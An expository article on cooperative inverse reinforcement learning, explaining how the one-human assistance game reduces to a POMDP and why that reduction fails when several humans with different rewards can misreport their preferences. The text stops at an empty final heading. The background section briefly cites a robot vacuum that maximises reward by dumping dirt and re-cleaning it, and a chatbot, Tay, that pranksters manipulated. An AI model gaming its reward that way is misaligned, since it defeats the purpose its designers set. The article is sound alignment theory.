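# Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning stops reducing to a POMDP when humans disagree

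## Background: planning with hidden information, alone and with others

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows which outcomes earn the reward, and the robot has to work that out, largely from what the human does. Recent papers mostly call the model an assistance game and the machine an assistant. The game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker when there is one human, but generally not when there are several humans who want different things. The models that explain this difference are older than CIRL and come from planning theory and game theory.

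### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker sees the current state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

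*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let V be the value of standing in the middle cell. A failed step leaves the walker there one period later, so V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. The value of the first cell is about 0.857. Larger MDPs can be solved the same way, by working out the value of each state and taking the action with the highest value. This requires a single scale on which to compare actions, a condition that usually goes unstated because it is obvious with one decision-maker.

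In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the decision-maker no longer sees the state. It receives an observation o, which has probability Z(o | s′, a) if action a has led to state s′. From its observations it forms a belief b, a probability distribution over the states, and after each step it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the world has moved, the factor in front weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results must then be rescaled to add up to 1. In Garrido-Merchán's two-state example, an object is in the left or the right room with probability 0.5 each and does not move, and a sensor names the correct room 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the probability of the left room is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5)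 = 0.85. After a second reading of "left", it is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second reading had been "right" instead, the probability would have returned to 0.5.

If two histories lead to the same belief, the same plan is best from then on. The planner can therefore forget the history and treat the belief as the state, which turns the POMDP back into an MDP whose states are probability distributions. Garrido-Merchán traces this result to a 1965 paper by Åström. The new problem is much bigger, but the goal is still to find the plan with the highest value.

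Information has a measurable value in such a problem. Suppose that entering the right room gives a reward of 1 and entering the wrong one gives −1. A guess without any reading is worth 0 on average, and a guess after one reading is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so a good planner will accept a penalty of up to 0.70 to get the reading. It needs no separate reward for gathering information.

### Several decision-makers

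Two robots that push a box together, each with its own sensors and little chance to talk, are separate decision-makers. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) defined the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, for such cases. Each agent receives its own observations and chooses its own actions, and the next state and the team's single shared reward depend on all the agents' actions. A joint policy gives each agent a rule for choosing its next action from its own history, and the problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

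Garrido-Merchán gives a version small enough to solve by hand. A victim is behind the left or the right door, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door, scores −10 if both enter the wrong one, and gets a penalty if they split up. Each rescuer has four possible decision rules (follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, always go right), so there are sixteen pairs to compare. With a penalty of 2, the best pair has both rescuers follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the team does better to ignore them and agree on a door beforehand, which yields 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but their usefulness depends on how large the penalty is.

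The trick that turned the POMDP into an MDP fails here, at least in its simple form. To predict the outcome, each rescuer needs a belief about the victim and also a belief about what the other rescuer has seen, because that determines which door the other will choose. The trick can be repaired by planning for the whole team from outside, and the result for one human and one assistant depends on such a repair.

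If each agent in a Dec-POMDP has its own reward function and everything else stays the same, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) conversely defines a Dec-POMDP as a POSG in which all the reward functions are the same. Garrido-Merchán remarks that the change takes one line of code in a simulator. With distinct rewards, however, there is in general no best joint policy. Suppose two friends choose between the opera and a football match. Going to the opera together is worth 2 to the first friend and 1 to the second, going to the football together is worth 1 and 2, and going separately is worth nothing to either. The first friend prefers the opera and the second prefers the football, so ranking the two plans requires somebody to decide how to weigh one friend's reward against the other's. *Bridging the Gap between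 Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) makes the general point that when the rewards do not align, a POSG is not an optimisation problem whose solution is always well defined.

| Model | Decision-makers | What each one sees | Payoffs | What people look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one | the best policy |
| POMDP | one | observations | one | the best policy, as a function of the belief |
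| Dec-POMDP | several | its own observations | one, common to all | the best joint policy |
| POSG | several | its own observations | one for each agent | an equilibrium |

### Best responses, types and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The two friends are in equilibrium if both go to the opera or both go to the football match. In a third equilibrium, each goes to his own favourite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other more often than not, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either gets in the other two equilibria. Knowing that players are in equilibrium is therefore rather little help in judging how well they are doing.

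When agents share a common payoff, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. If one agent could gain by deviating from it, the team would gain too, so the policy would not have been the best. But an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy. Suppose two agents share a payoff of 100 if both choose B, 0 if both choose A, and −50 if they choose differently. "Both choose A" is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to B alone would lower the payoff by 50. A planner controlling both agents would switch them both to B and raise the payoff to 100.

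So far the players have known one another's payoffs. John Harsanyi showed in the late 1960s how to drop that assumption. Each player has a type, which represents whatever he privately knows that bears on the game, especially what he wants. The types are drawn at random from a distribution that everybody knows, and each player learns only his own. In an assistance game, a human's type is the parameter of her reward function, written θ when there is one human and θ_i for human i when there are several. A player's strategy now has to specify what he would do for each type he could have.

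When players with types move in turn, they learn about one another from the moves. The solution concept for such games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Each strategy must be a best response at every point of the game, given the beliefs held there. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, which is after any move that has positive probability under the strategies.

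A standard example is a game in which a sender chooses whether to offer a receiver a gift. The sender is a friend with probability 0.8 and an enemy with probability 0.2. Either type gains 1 if the receiver accepts the gift, loses 1 if the receiver refuses it, and gets 0 by sending nothing. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a friend's gift, loses 1 by accepting an enemy's, and gets 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium both types send gifts, so a gift is no evidence of the sender's type and the receiver still believes the sender is a friend with probability 0.8. Accepting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the receiver, and nobody can gain by acting differently. In another equilibrium nobody sends a gift, because the receiver would assume it came from an enemy and refuse it. Bayes' rule doesn't constrain this suspicion, however absurd it may look, because no gift is ever sent. There is no equilibrium in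 which only friends send gifts, because the receiver would accept every gift and enemies would then gain by sending them too.

The sensor in the two rooms was right 85% of the time regardless of anyone's intentions. The gift has no fixed reliability, because it is evidence of friendship only to the extent that friends send gifts more readily than enemies do, and enemies can choose how often to send them. Garrido-Merchán singles out the possibility that a player may want to conceal his type as the one feature of games with types that has no single-agent counterpart.

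### An assistant that is unsure what people want

One reason to build an assistant that doesn't know its goal is that people are bad at stating their purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A better planner would not help, because the fault is in the reward function. An assistant that is certain of a wrong objective has no reason to consult anyone about it, whereas one with a belief over several objectives does, because what it learns could improve its choice of action. The sensor reading was worth 0.70 for the same reason.

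In the assistance game, the assistant aims to maximize the human's reward but doesn't know at the start what that reward is. If a person's behaviour in the morning shows a desire for coffee, the assistant should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The game begins with a random draw of the reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players then act at each step, seeing the state and each other's past actions, and both receive the reward that θ determines.

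The human knows that the assistant is learning from her, so she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the assistant starts with all values of θ equally likely and assumes that she simply makes the pair she values most. If θ = 0.51, two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two paperclips. But the assistant would infer from this only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the assistant infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

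Neither player needs to be told to teach or to learn, because the common reward motivates both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains this using the gift example. The human is a sender with a private type, and the robot is a receiver. Unlike in signalling games in general, the receiver aims to maximise the sender's utility, so the two cannot be adversaries.

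### From one human to several

In 2014, Fern and colleagues studied the problem of helping someone with an unknown goal under the name "hidden-goal MDP", treating the human as part of the environment. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player, which gives her a reason to teach, and proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP. In their discussion of related work, they suggested but did not pursue a version "akin to mechanism design", in which the robot tries to maximise collective utility for a group of humans who may have competing objectives. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people, each acting on private information, still produce the outcome the designer wants. The comparison suggests that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already expected the humans in such a group to have their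 own reasons for what they revealed.

Four years later, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to several humans, or principals, meaning people on whose behalf somebody else acts. Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, from the original team, were among its co-authors. The robot maximises an aggregate of the humans' rewards, such as their sum, while each human maximises her own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and a human may do better by misrepresenting what she wants. A second paper later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), offered a real case for comparison. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the messages people sent it. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters had it mixing racist comments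 into its conversation, partly because their messages were so extreme. Tay was not an assistance game, and the pranksters were hardly principals, but its users had different wishes and it took their input at face value.

Much of the newer work still considers only one human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the game up from the ten or so possible reward parameters of earlier experiments to about 10^400. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) again looks for the best strategy for a two-player team. All three papers assume that the human and the assistant share a goal.

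The single-human game has four convenient features: only one player has a secret, both players know the distribution it came from, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same payoff. Which of these features made the game a planning problem, and what is left to compute when a second human who wants something different joins?

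## How the game with one human becomes a POMDP

An assistance game has two decision-makers with different information, which makes it a Dec-POMDP. Like the two rescuers, the players need an outside planner to make a plan for both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took this approach from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a general version for teams that share part of what they see. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier uses for particular patterns of sharing, such as teams whose members learn one another's observations after a delay.

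### The coordinator

In the smallest example in Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers see a common signal, which is 0 or 1. Each also sees a private signal, again 0 or 1, and then chooses one of two actions. A strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of common and private signals, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 16² = 256 strategy pairs to compare.

A coordinator who sees only the common signal could give each controller a decision rule, such as "take the action that matches your private signal". It gives rules rather than actions because the right actions depend on the private signals. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs of rules for each value of the common signal and 32 pairs in all. Searching these 32 pairs finds a best strategy, just as the search over 256 does.

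Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, call the coordinator "fictitious". No separate agent is needed, because each controller knows everything the coordinator knows and can do the same calculation, then apply the resulting rule to their own private signal.

### The theorem and its proof

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of world states, A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the assistant, and Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) and the shared reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) depend on both players' actions. P₀ is the joint distribution over the initial state and θ, and γ is the discount factor, as before.

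The players choose their actions at the same time. Both can see the public history h, which is the record of all states and actions so far. The human's policy π^H maps h and θ to an action, while the assistant's policy π^R uses only h. Rewards count towards the total but are not part of h, because an assistant that saw its reward would often learn θ at once.

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, in which some policy matches the expected discounted reward of any given policy pair in the game. The proof starts by writing down the coordinator's problem:

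- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ).
- An action is a pair (δ, a^R), where δ is a decision rule that assigns a human action to every θ in Θ, and a^R is an action for the assistant.
- The world moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a^R), and θ stays as it is.
- The coordinator then observes the human's action, δ(θ), and the new state s′.
- The reward is R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ).

This is a POMDP if the next hidden state and the next observation depend on the past only through the current hidden state and the current action. They do, because θ and δ together determine the human's action, and T then gives the distribution over the next world state.

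The coordinator can copy any policy pair from the game. After each public history h, it chooses the rule δ with δ(θ) = π^H(h, θ) for every θ, and the assistant action π^R(h). Every combination of a θ and a public history then has the same probability in the POMDP as in the game, by induction on the length of the history. The probabilities match at the start because both problems use P₀. If they match up to some history h, then for each θ the human and the assistant act the same way next in both problems, and the next state follows the same T, so the probabilities also match one step later. Since θ and the history determine every reward, the expected total reward is the same in both problems.

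The theorem as stated stops there, but using it also requires turning a coordinator policy back into a policy pair for the game. Any coordinator policy may depend on the coordinator's earlier rules as well as the public history, but, as Nayyar and colleagues point out, anyone who knows the policy can reconstruct those rules from the history. The human can therefore work out which rule δ the coordinator would choose after h and take the action δ(θ). The assistant works out a^R in the same way. The same induction shows that the totals agree. So the best policy in the POMDP and the best policy pair in the game have equal value, and a solution of one yields a solution of the other.

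### What the assistant comes to believe

The coordinator sees the world state, so the only thing left for it to hold a belief about is θ. When the human takes action a^H under the rule δ, the belief changes as follows:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a^H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise.

The transition probability cancels because, given a^H, it is the same for every θ. The update only rules out the types that would have acted differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

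The update requires δ, the human's decision rule. The coordinator knows the rule because it chose it, and the assistant knows it because it can repeat the coordinator's calculation. As with the gift, what a human action reveals depends on the rule behind it. In the office-supplies game, let θ be the value of a paperclip, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely at first, and suppose the human makes two staples. If her rule was to make whatever pair she values most, the assistant now estimates θ at 1/4. If her rule was to make two staples only when θ is below 1/3, the estimate is 1/6. If her rule was to make two staples whatever the value of θ, the estimate stays at 1/2.

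As a corollary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depends on those and θ. *AssistanceZero* cites their work for a stronger claim, that an optimal human needs only the state and θ. That does not hold in general. Suppose there are four equally likely types, two buttons, and a world that looks the same after each press. A human who looks only at the state and θ must choose both presses by the same rule, so the assistant cannot reliably tell the four types apart from two presses. It can if she also keeps track of what her first press conveyed.

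### Paperclips and staples, solved

The earlier calculation covered only θ = 0.51, but the coordinator needs a rule for every θ.

The assistant moves last and learns nothing more, so it does best to act on its average estimate of θ. If that estimate is m, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. Making 50 of each is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

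Suppose the assistant answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips, two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. Counting her own two items, the human gets 92θ from making two paperclips, 92(1 − θ) from two staples, and 51 from one of each. She should make the mixed pair when 51 is at least as large as both other totals, which is when θ is in [41/92, 51/92], or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. The assistant's answers are then right as well, because its estimate of θ is 0.5 after a mixed pair and about 0.78 after two paperclips, well above 5/9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same interval for the optimal equilibrium. A human who ignored the assistant would make the mixed pair only at exactly θ = 0.5.

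Averaged over all values of θ, the human gets 69 by ignoring the assistant and 69.27 by teaching it. If the assistant had known θ from the start, the human would get 69.28. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all of the loss caused by the assistant's ignorance, though that loss is small in this game. The gain is concentrated among humans who are close to indifferent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task in which a human steers a robot around a grid for a while, and then the robot acts alone. A human who only collects reward goes to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A human who plans to help the robot learn also visits the other rewarding area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the second kind of demonstration. An approximate formula, rather than people, generated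 the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that teaching helps the robot but doesn't show that people teach this way.

### The price, and how to avoid most of it

The coordinator's POMDP has a small hidden state but many actions. Each action pairs a decision rule for the human, which assigns a human action to every type, with one assistant action, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| in total. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a cooking game in which θ is the dish the human wants, and at each step each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. With two ingredients, each player has three actions. The coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions if there are two possible dishes, and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 if there are six.

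Malik and colleagues remove the exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything. Suppose the planner is evaluating a plan for the assistant, which consists of an action a^R now and, for each human action a^H it might see, a plan v(a^H) to continue with. Working backwards from the end of the game, the planner already knows what each continuation is worth in each state and for each θ. Write α_v(s, θ) for that worth. A human who knows s and θ can then compare her actions directly, and the value of the assistant's plan is

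α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a^H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) × α_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

The planner takes the maximum for each θ separately. With six recipes and three actions, this takes 18 comparisons, while a list of all the rules would have 729 entries. The result is the same as searching the full list because, once the assistant's plan is fixed, the reward for a human of one type doesn't depend on what the other types would have done. The other types affect only which assistant plan is best, and the planner decides that afterwards by averaging α over the belief. The same formula also works for a human who chooses noisily among her options instead of always taking the best one.

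Malik and colleagues timed both methods on the cooking game with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | ran out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified method is about 60 times faster than the standard one with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified method's running time still rises steeply with the extra ingredient. Each plan for the assistant has to include a continuation for every action the human might take, so the number of plans still grows very rapidly with the number of human actions.

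### What the proof assumes

The reduction requires the human and the assistant to receive identical payoffs, because the coordinator needs a single total to maximise when choosing the best policy. Translating between the game and the POMDP, in either direction, doesn't require this, since a coordinator can imitate any pair of policies whatever the players want. Identical payoffs also give the human a reason to follow her rule, since the best joint policy is then always an equilibrium. Malik and colleagues' shortcut depends on identical payoffs too, because it lets the human maximise her own value and counts the result as the coordinator's maximum.

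θ must be the only private information. In a general Dec-POMDP the coordinator's hidden state has to include every agent's whole history of private observations, which grows at each step and helps to make such problems NEXP-complete, a class far beyond practical computation in the worst case. In CIRL the human's secret is a single parameter that never changes, and the assistant has no secret at all, which is why the coordinator can give it a plain action and not a rule.

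Both players must also start from the same prior, P₀. The human chooses her action for its effect on the assistant's belief, so she has to know what that belief is. If she is wrong about the assistant's prior, she will choose actions suited to a belief the assistant doesn't hold.

Finally, the players must settle on their policies before the human sees θ. An action's meaning depends on what the other types would have done, so a plan has to cover every type. The players also have to settle on the same plan, and there may be several good ones. In the cooking game, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and a soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. In the solution that Malik and colleagues describe, the assistant starts with meat, while the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. They say she pauses because adding an ingredient would be more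 likely to confuse the assistant. But if both players had agreed that bread means a sandwich, adding bread would have identified it just as well, and they would have finished just as soon. An assistant expecting that convention would not know how to interpret a pause.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players with a common plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they leave the question of how two independent players arrive at one to later work. Malik and colleagues measured what happens when the human does not follow the plan. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish over 90% of the time if the human taught as the solution prescribes, and about 70% of the time if she chose her actions as though she were alone. Their small pilot study suggested that real people do teach a robot they are working with, but they call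 it very preliminary.

### How far the solutions reach

One way to avoid the problem of agreement is to fix the human's policy instead of looking for the best pair of policies. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP in which it chooses only its own actions. *AssistanceZero* tests this approach in a version of Minecraft where the human can see the plan of a house and the assistant cannot. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, each incorrect change loses 1, and there are over 20,000 possible actions. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and the penalties discouraged further building. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead. With a simulated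 human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work at scale, but it concerns only the assistant's half of the game. The simulated human combines planning with habits learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Its policy does not adapt to the assistant, so the two cannot develop a better convention together.

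In July 2026 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed how well fast algorithms can do at both halves in a repeated version of the game. In each round the human sees a fresh θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both observe and receive the reward. The human has |A^H|^|Θ| policies and the assistant has |A^R|^|A^H|. For any given assistant policy, the human's best reply is easy to find one θ at a time, which Malik and colleagues exploit. Choosing the assistant's response to every human action is the hard part. The algorithms guarantee that in the long run the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

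They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. So even with a shared payoff and a single human, a best policy pair exists but may be hard to find. The bound concerns the hardest games, and particular games may be much easier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in a long interaction with one unchanging θ, the case CIRL originally described.

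*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, identifies a class of easy games. Two blocks are already stacked. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot does. Suppose the robot assumes she is building alone and starts with a probability of 0.2 on the first shape. If she places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 1/3, because someone building the first shape would certainly make that move and someone building the second would make it half the time. The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. If she wants the first shape, she cannot get it, however rational the robot takes her to be.

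The solution takes one round of best responses. The human chooses her block knowing how such a robot would interpret it, and the robot then interprets the block assuming she chose it that way. A block at the side now means the first shape and a block on top means the second. Neither signal reduces the reward, because the second shape needs a block in both places and it doesn't matter who places which. The paper proves that whenever each goal has its own actions in this sense, and the human can signal without reducing the reward, the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game and can be computed in time proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|.

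In the block example, the derivation relies on assuming that the robot the human imagines occasionally errs, and that she is rational enough to exploit even a tiny advantage. If that robot always took its best action, the human who wants the first shape would be indifferent between her two moves. The block example is the only test so far. The office-supplies game falls outside the class because three demonstrations cannot single out every value of θ between 0 and 1, and at θ = 0.51 the human gives up 0.02 of her own reward to teach.

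## Several humans: a shared payoff keeps the POMDP, divergent payoffs lose it

Adding a second human to an assistance game usually means that more people have private information and that they want different things. Only the disagreement breaks the reduction to a POMDP. This becomes clear if we first add humans who share a payoff and then let their payoffs differ.

### Many humans, one payoff

Suppose two sisters ask an assistant to choose a present for their mother. One knows what their mother already owns, and the other knows what she has been wishing for. Both just want to please her. Each sister has private information that bears on the reward, so each has a type, but the reward is the same for everyone. Fickinger and colleagues note that earlier research on robots working with groups of people also commonly gave the robot and the humans a shared payoff, but the robot already knew what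 it was.

In general there are N humans. Human i knows θ_i, everyone sees the state and all the actions, and all the humans and the assistant receive the reward R(s, a_1, …, a_N, a^R; θ_1, …, θ_N). The coordinator's problem looks the same as with one human, except that the lists are longer:

- The hidden state is (s, θ_1, …, θ_N), a member of S × Θ_1 × … × Θ_N.
- An action is (δ_1, …, δ_N, a^R), where δ_i assigns an action of human i to every type in Θ_i.

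Each human i then takes the action δ_i(θ_i), and the transitions, observations and rewards follow as before. The earlier proof didn't depend on there being only one human, so it still applies. Nayyar and colleagues proved the coordinator result for any number of controllers, as long as they all share one cost function. Since the best joint policy for a common payoff is always an equilibrium, no human has a reason to deviate from her rule.

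The belief update also carries over:

b′(θ_1, …, θ_N) ∝ b(θ_1, …, θ_N) if δ_i(θ_i) = a_i for every i, and b′(θ_1, …, θ_N) = 0 otherwise.

If the types are independent at the start, they remain independent, because each action rules out types of only one human. For three humans with five types each, the coordinator can then keep three separate distributions, which take 12 numbers in total to describe. If the types are correlated, as they might be among neighbours with similar tastes, one person's action is also evidence about the others. The coordinator then needs a single distribution over all 125 combinations, which takes 124 numbers.

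The number of decision rules grows much faster. A human with 4 actions and 5 types has 4⁵ = 1,024 rules. Three such humans have 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of rules, and the coordinator must pair each combination with an action for the assistant. With eight possible pieces of private information per agent instead of five, Garrido-Merchán counts 65,536 rules for each of three agents, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single time step.

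The shortcut that Malik and colleagues found for one human does not remove this difficulty. It chooses the best human action for each θ separately, which works because the human knows all of θ. When two humans each know half of θ, choosing the best pair of actions for each combination (θ_1, θ_2) would let each human's action depend on the half that only the other knows. In the rescuer example, a planner who saw both signals would score 6 on average, while the two rescuers on their own can reach only 5.36 or 0, depending on the penalty for splitting up.

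A faster method holds everyone's rules fixed except one human's, improves hers one type at a time, and then moves on to the next human. In the example above, a full round needs only 60 comparisons, 20 for each human. The method stops when no single player can improve the result, and Nayyar and colleagues warn that the resulting plan is in general not the best one. Planning for several humans with one payoff is therefore harder than planning for one, but a best plan still exists, and it is still the solution of a POMDP.

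### Each human has her own reward

A multi-principal assistance game gives each human a separate reward function. Written in the style of the one-human game, it is a tuple ⟨S, {A_1, …, A_N, A^R}, T, {Θ_i, R_i}, W, P₀, γ⟩, where P₀ is now the joint distribution over the initial state and all the types. Human i privately learns θ_i. If π = (π_1, …, π_N, π^R) lists everyone's policies and a_t lists everyone's actions at time t, her expected total reward is

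J_i(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t, a_t; θ_i)]

and she chooses π_i to make it as large as possible. The assistant instead maximises

J^R(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t W(R_1(s_t, a_t; θ_1), …, R_N(s_t, a_t; θ_N))]

where W is the social welfare function. At every point in the game, the assistant takes the action with the highest expected welfare from then on, given its belief about the types and the way it expects the humans to play. It cannot commit itself in advance to doing anything else.

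Fickinger and colleagues write out the case in which the humans first give demonstrations and the assistant then acts. The tuple above extends their payoffs to a game in which everybody can act throughout. They mention two choices of W. The utilitarian one adds up the rewards, and the egalitarian one takes the smallest.

The assistant's best behaviour can also depend on what W is applied to. In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues combine the humans' reward functions into one, so W applies to the rewards in each state. In the second, they apply W to the humans' total rewards over the assistant's whole trajectory. Suppose that on each of two days the assistant can give a reward of 1 to one of two people. If W takes the smaller of each day's rewards, the result is 0 whatever the assistant does, so it has no reason to let them take turns. If W takes the smaller of the two totals, taking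 turns scores 1 and favouring one person scores 0. If W is a sum, the result is 2 in every case. From here on W is the plain sum, which assumes that one person's units of reward are comparable with another's.

With one human, the assistant's payoff was the human's own. With several humans, J^R is the sum of all the J_i and in general differs from each of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had contrasted CIRL with principal–agent models in economics, in which an employer tries to get good work out of an employee who has desires of his own. They argued that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the right reward function could program it in. Conflicting desires return when there are several humans, but they begin among the people being served, rather than between employer and employee as economists usually assume. The assistant still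 wants nothing for itself, but because it serves everyone, its objective conflicts to some extent with each person's.

### Ana, Ben and a free button

An assistant must choose X or Y on behalf of Ana and Ben. Everybody knows that Ben gets 2 from Y and nothing from X. Ana gets nothing from Y, and from X she gets 4 if her wish for it is strong and 1 if it is weak. Only she knows which it is. The probability of a strong wish is 0.3.

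| Ana's wish | Probability | Assistant chooses X | Assistant chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.3 | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 2 |
| weak | 0.7 | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 2 |

Before the assistant chooses, Ana may press a button. Pressing is free and has no effect except that the assistant sees it.

If the assistant assigns probability p to Ana's wish being strong, the expected sum of rewards from X is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Y always gives a sum of 2, so X is better only if p is above 1/3. Since 0.3 is slightly less than that, an assistant that learns nothing from Ana should choose Y.

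A coordinator can do better by using the button. It tells Ana to press only if her wish is strong, and has the assistant choose X only after a press. Expected welfare is then 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6. No plan can beat this, because the assistant chooses the option with the larger sum in both cases. The first-best value of the game is therefore 2.6, and the button can add at most 0.6 to the 2 the assistant would get without it.

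Now suppose Ana's wish is weak. If she follows her rule, the assistant chooses Y and she gets nothing, but if she presses, it chooses X, so she gets 1 and Ben loses 2. If Ana presses whatever her wish and the assistant still follows the plan, expected welfare is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than without a button.

The difficulty disappears if Ana cares about the sum. With a weak wish, she would compare 1 from X with 2 from Y and not press the button, and with a strong wish, she would compare 4 with 2 and press it. She can even care less about Ben's reward than her own. If she counts each unit of his reward as half a unit of hers, she gains nothing from a false press, and if she counts it as slightly more than half, she strictly prefers to be truthful.

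### Where the proof breaks

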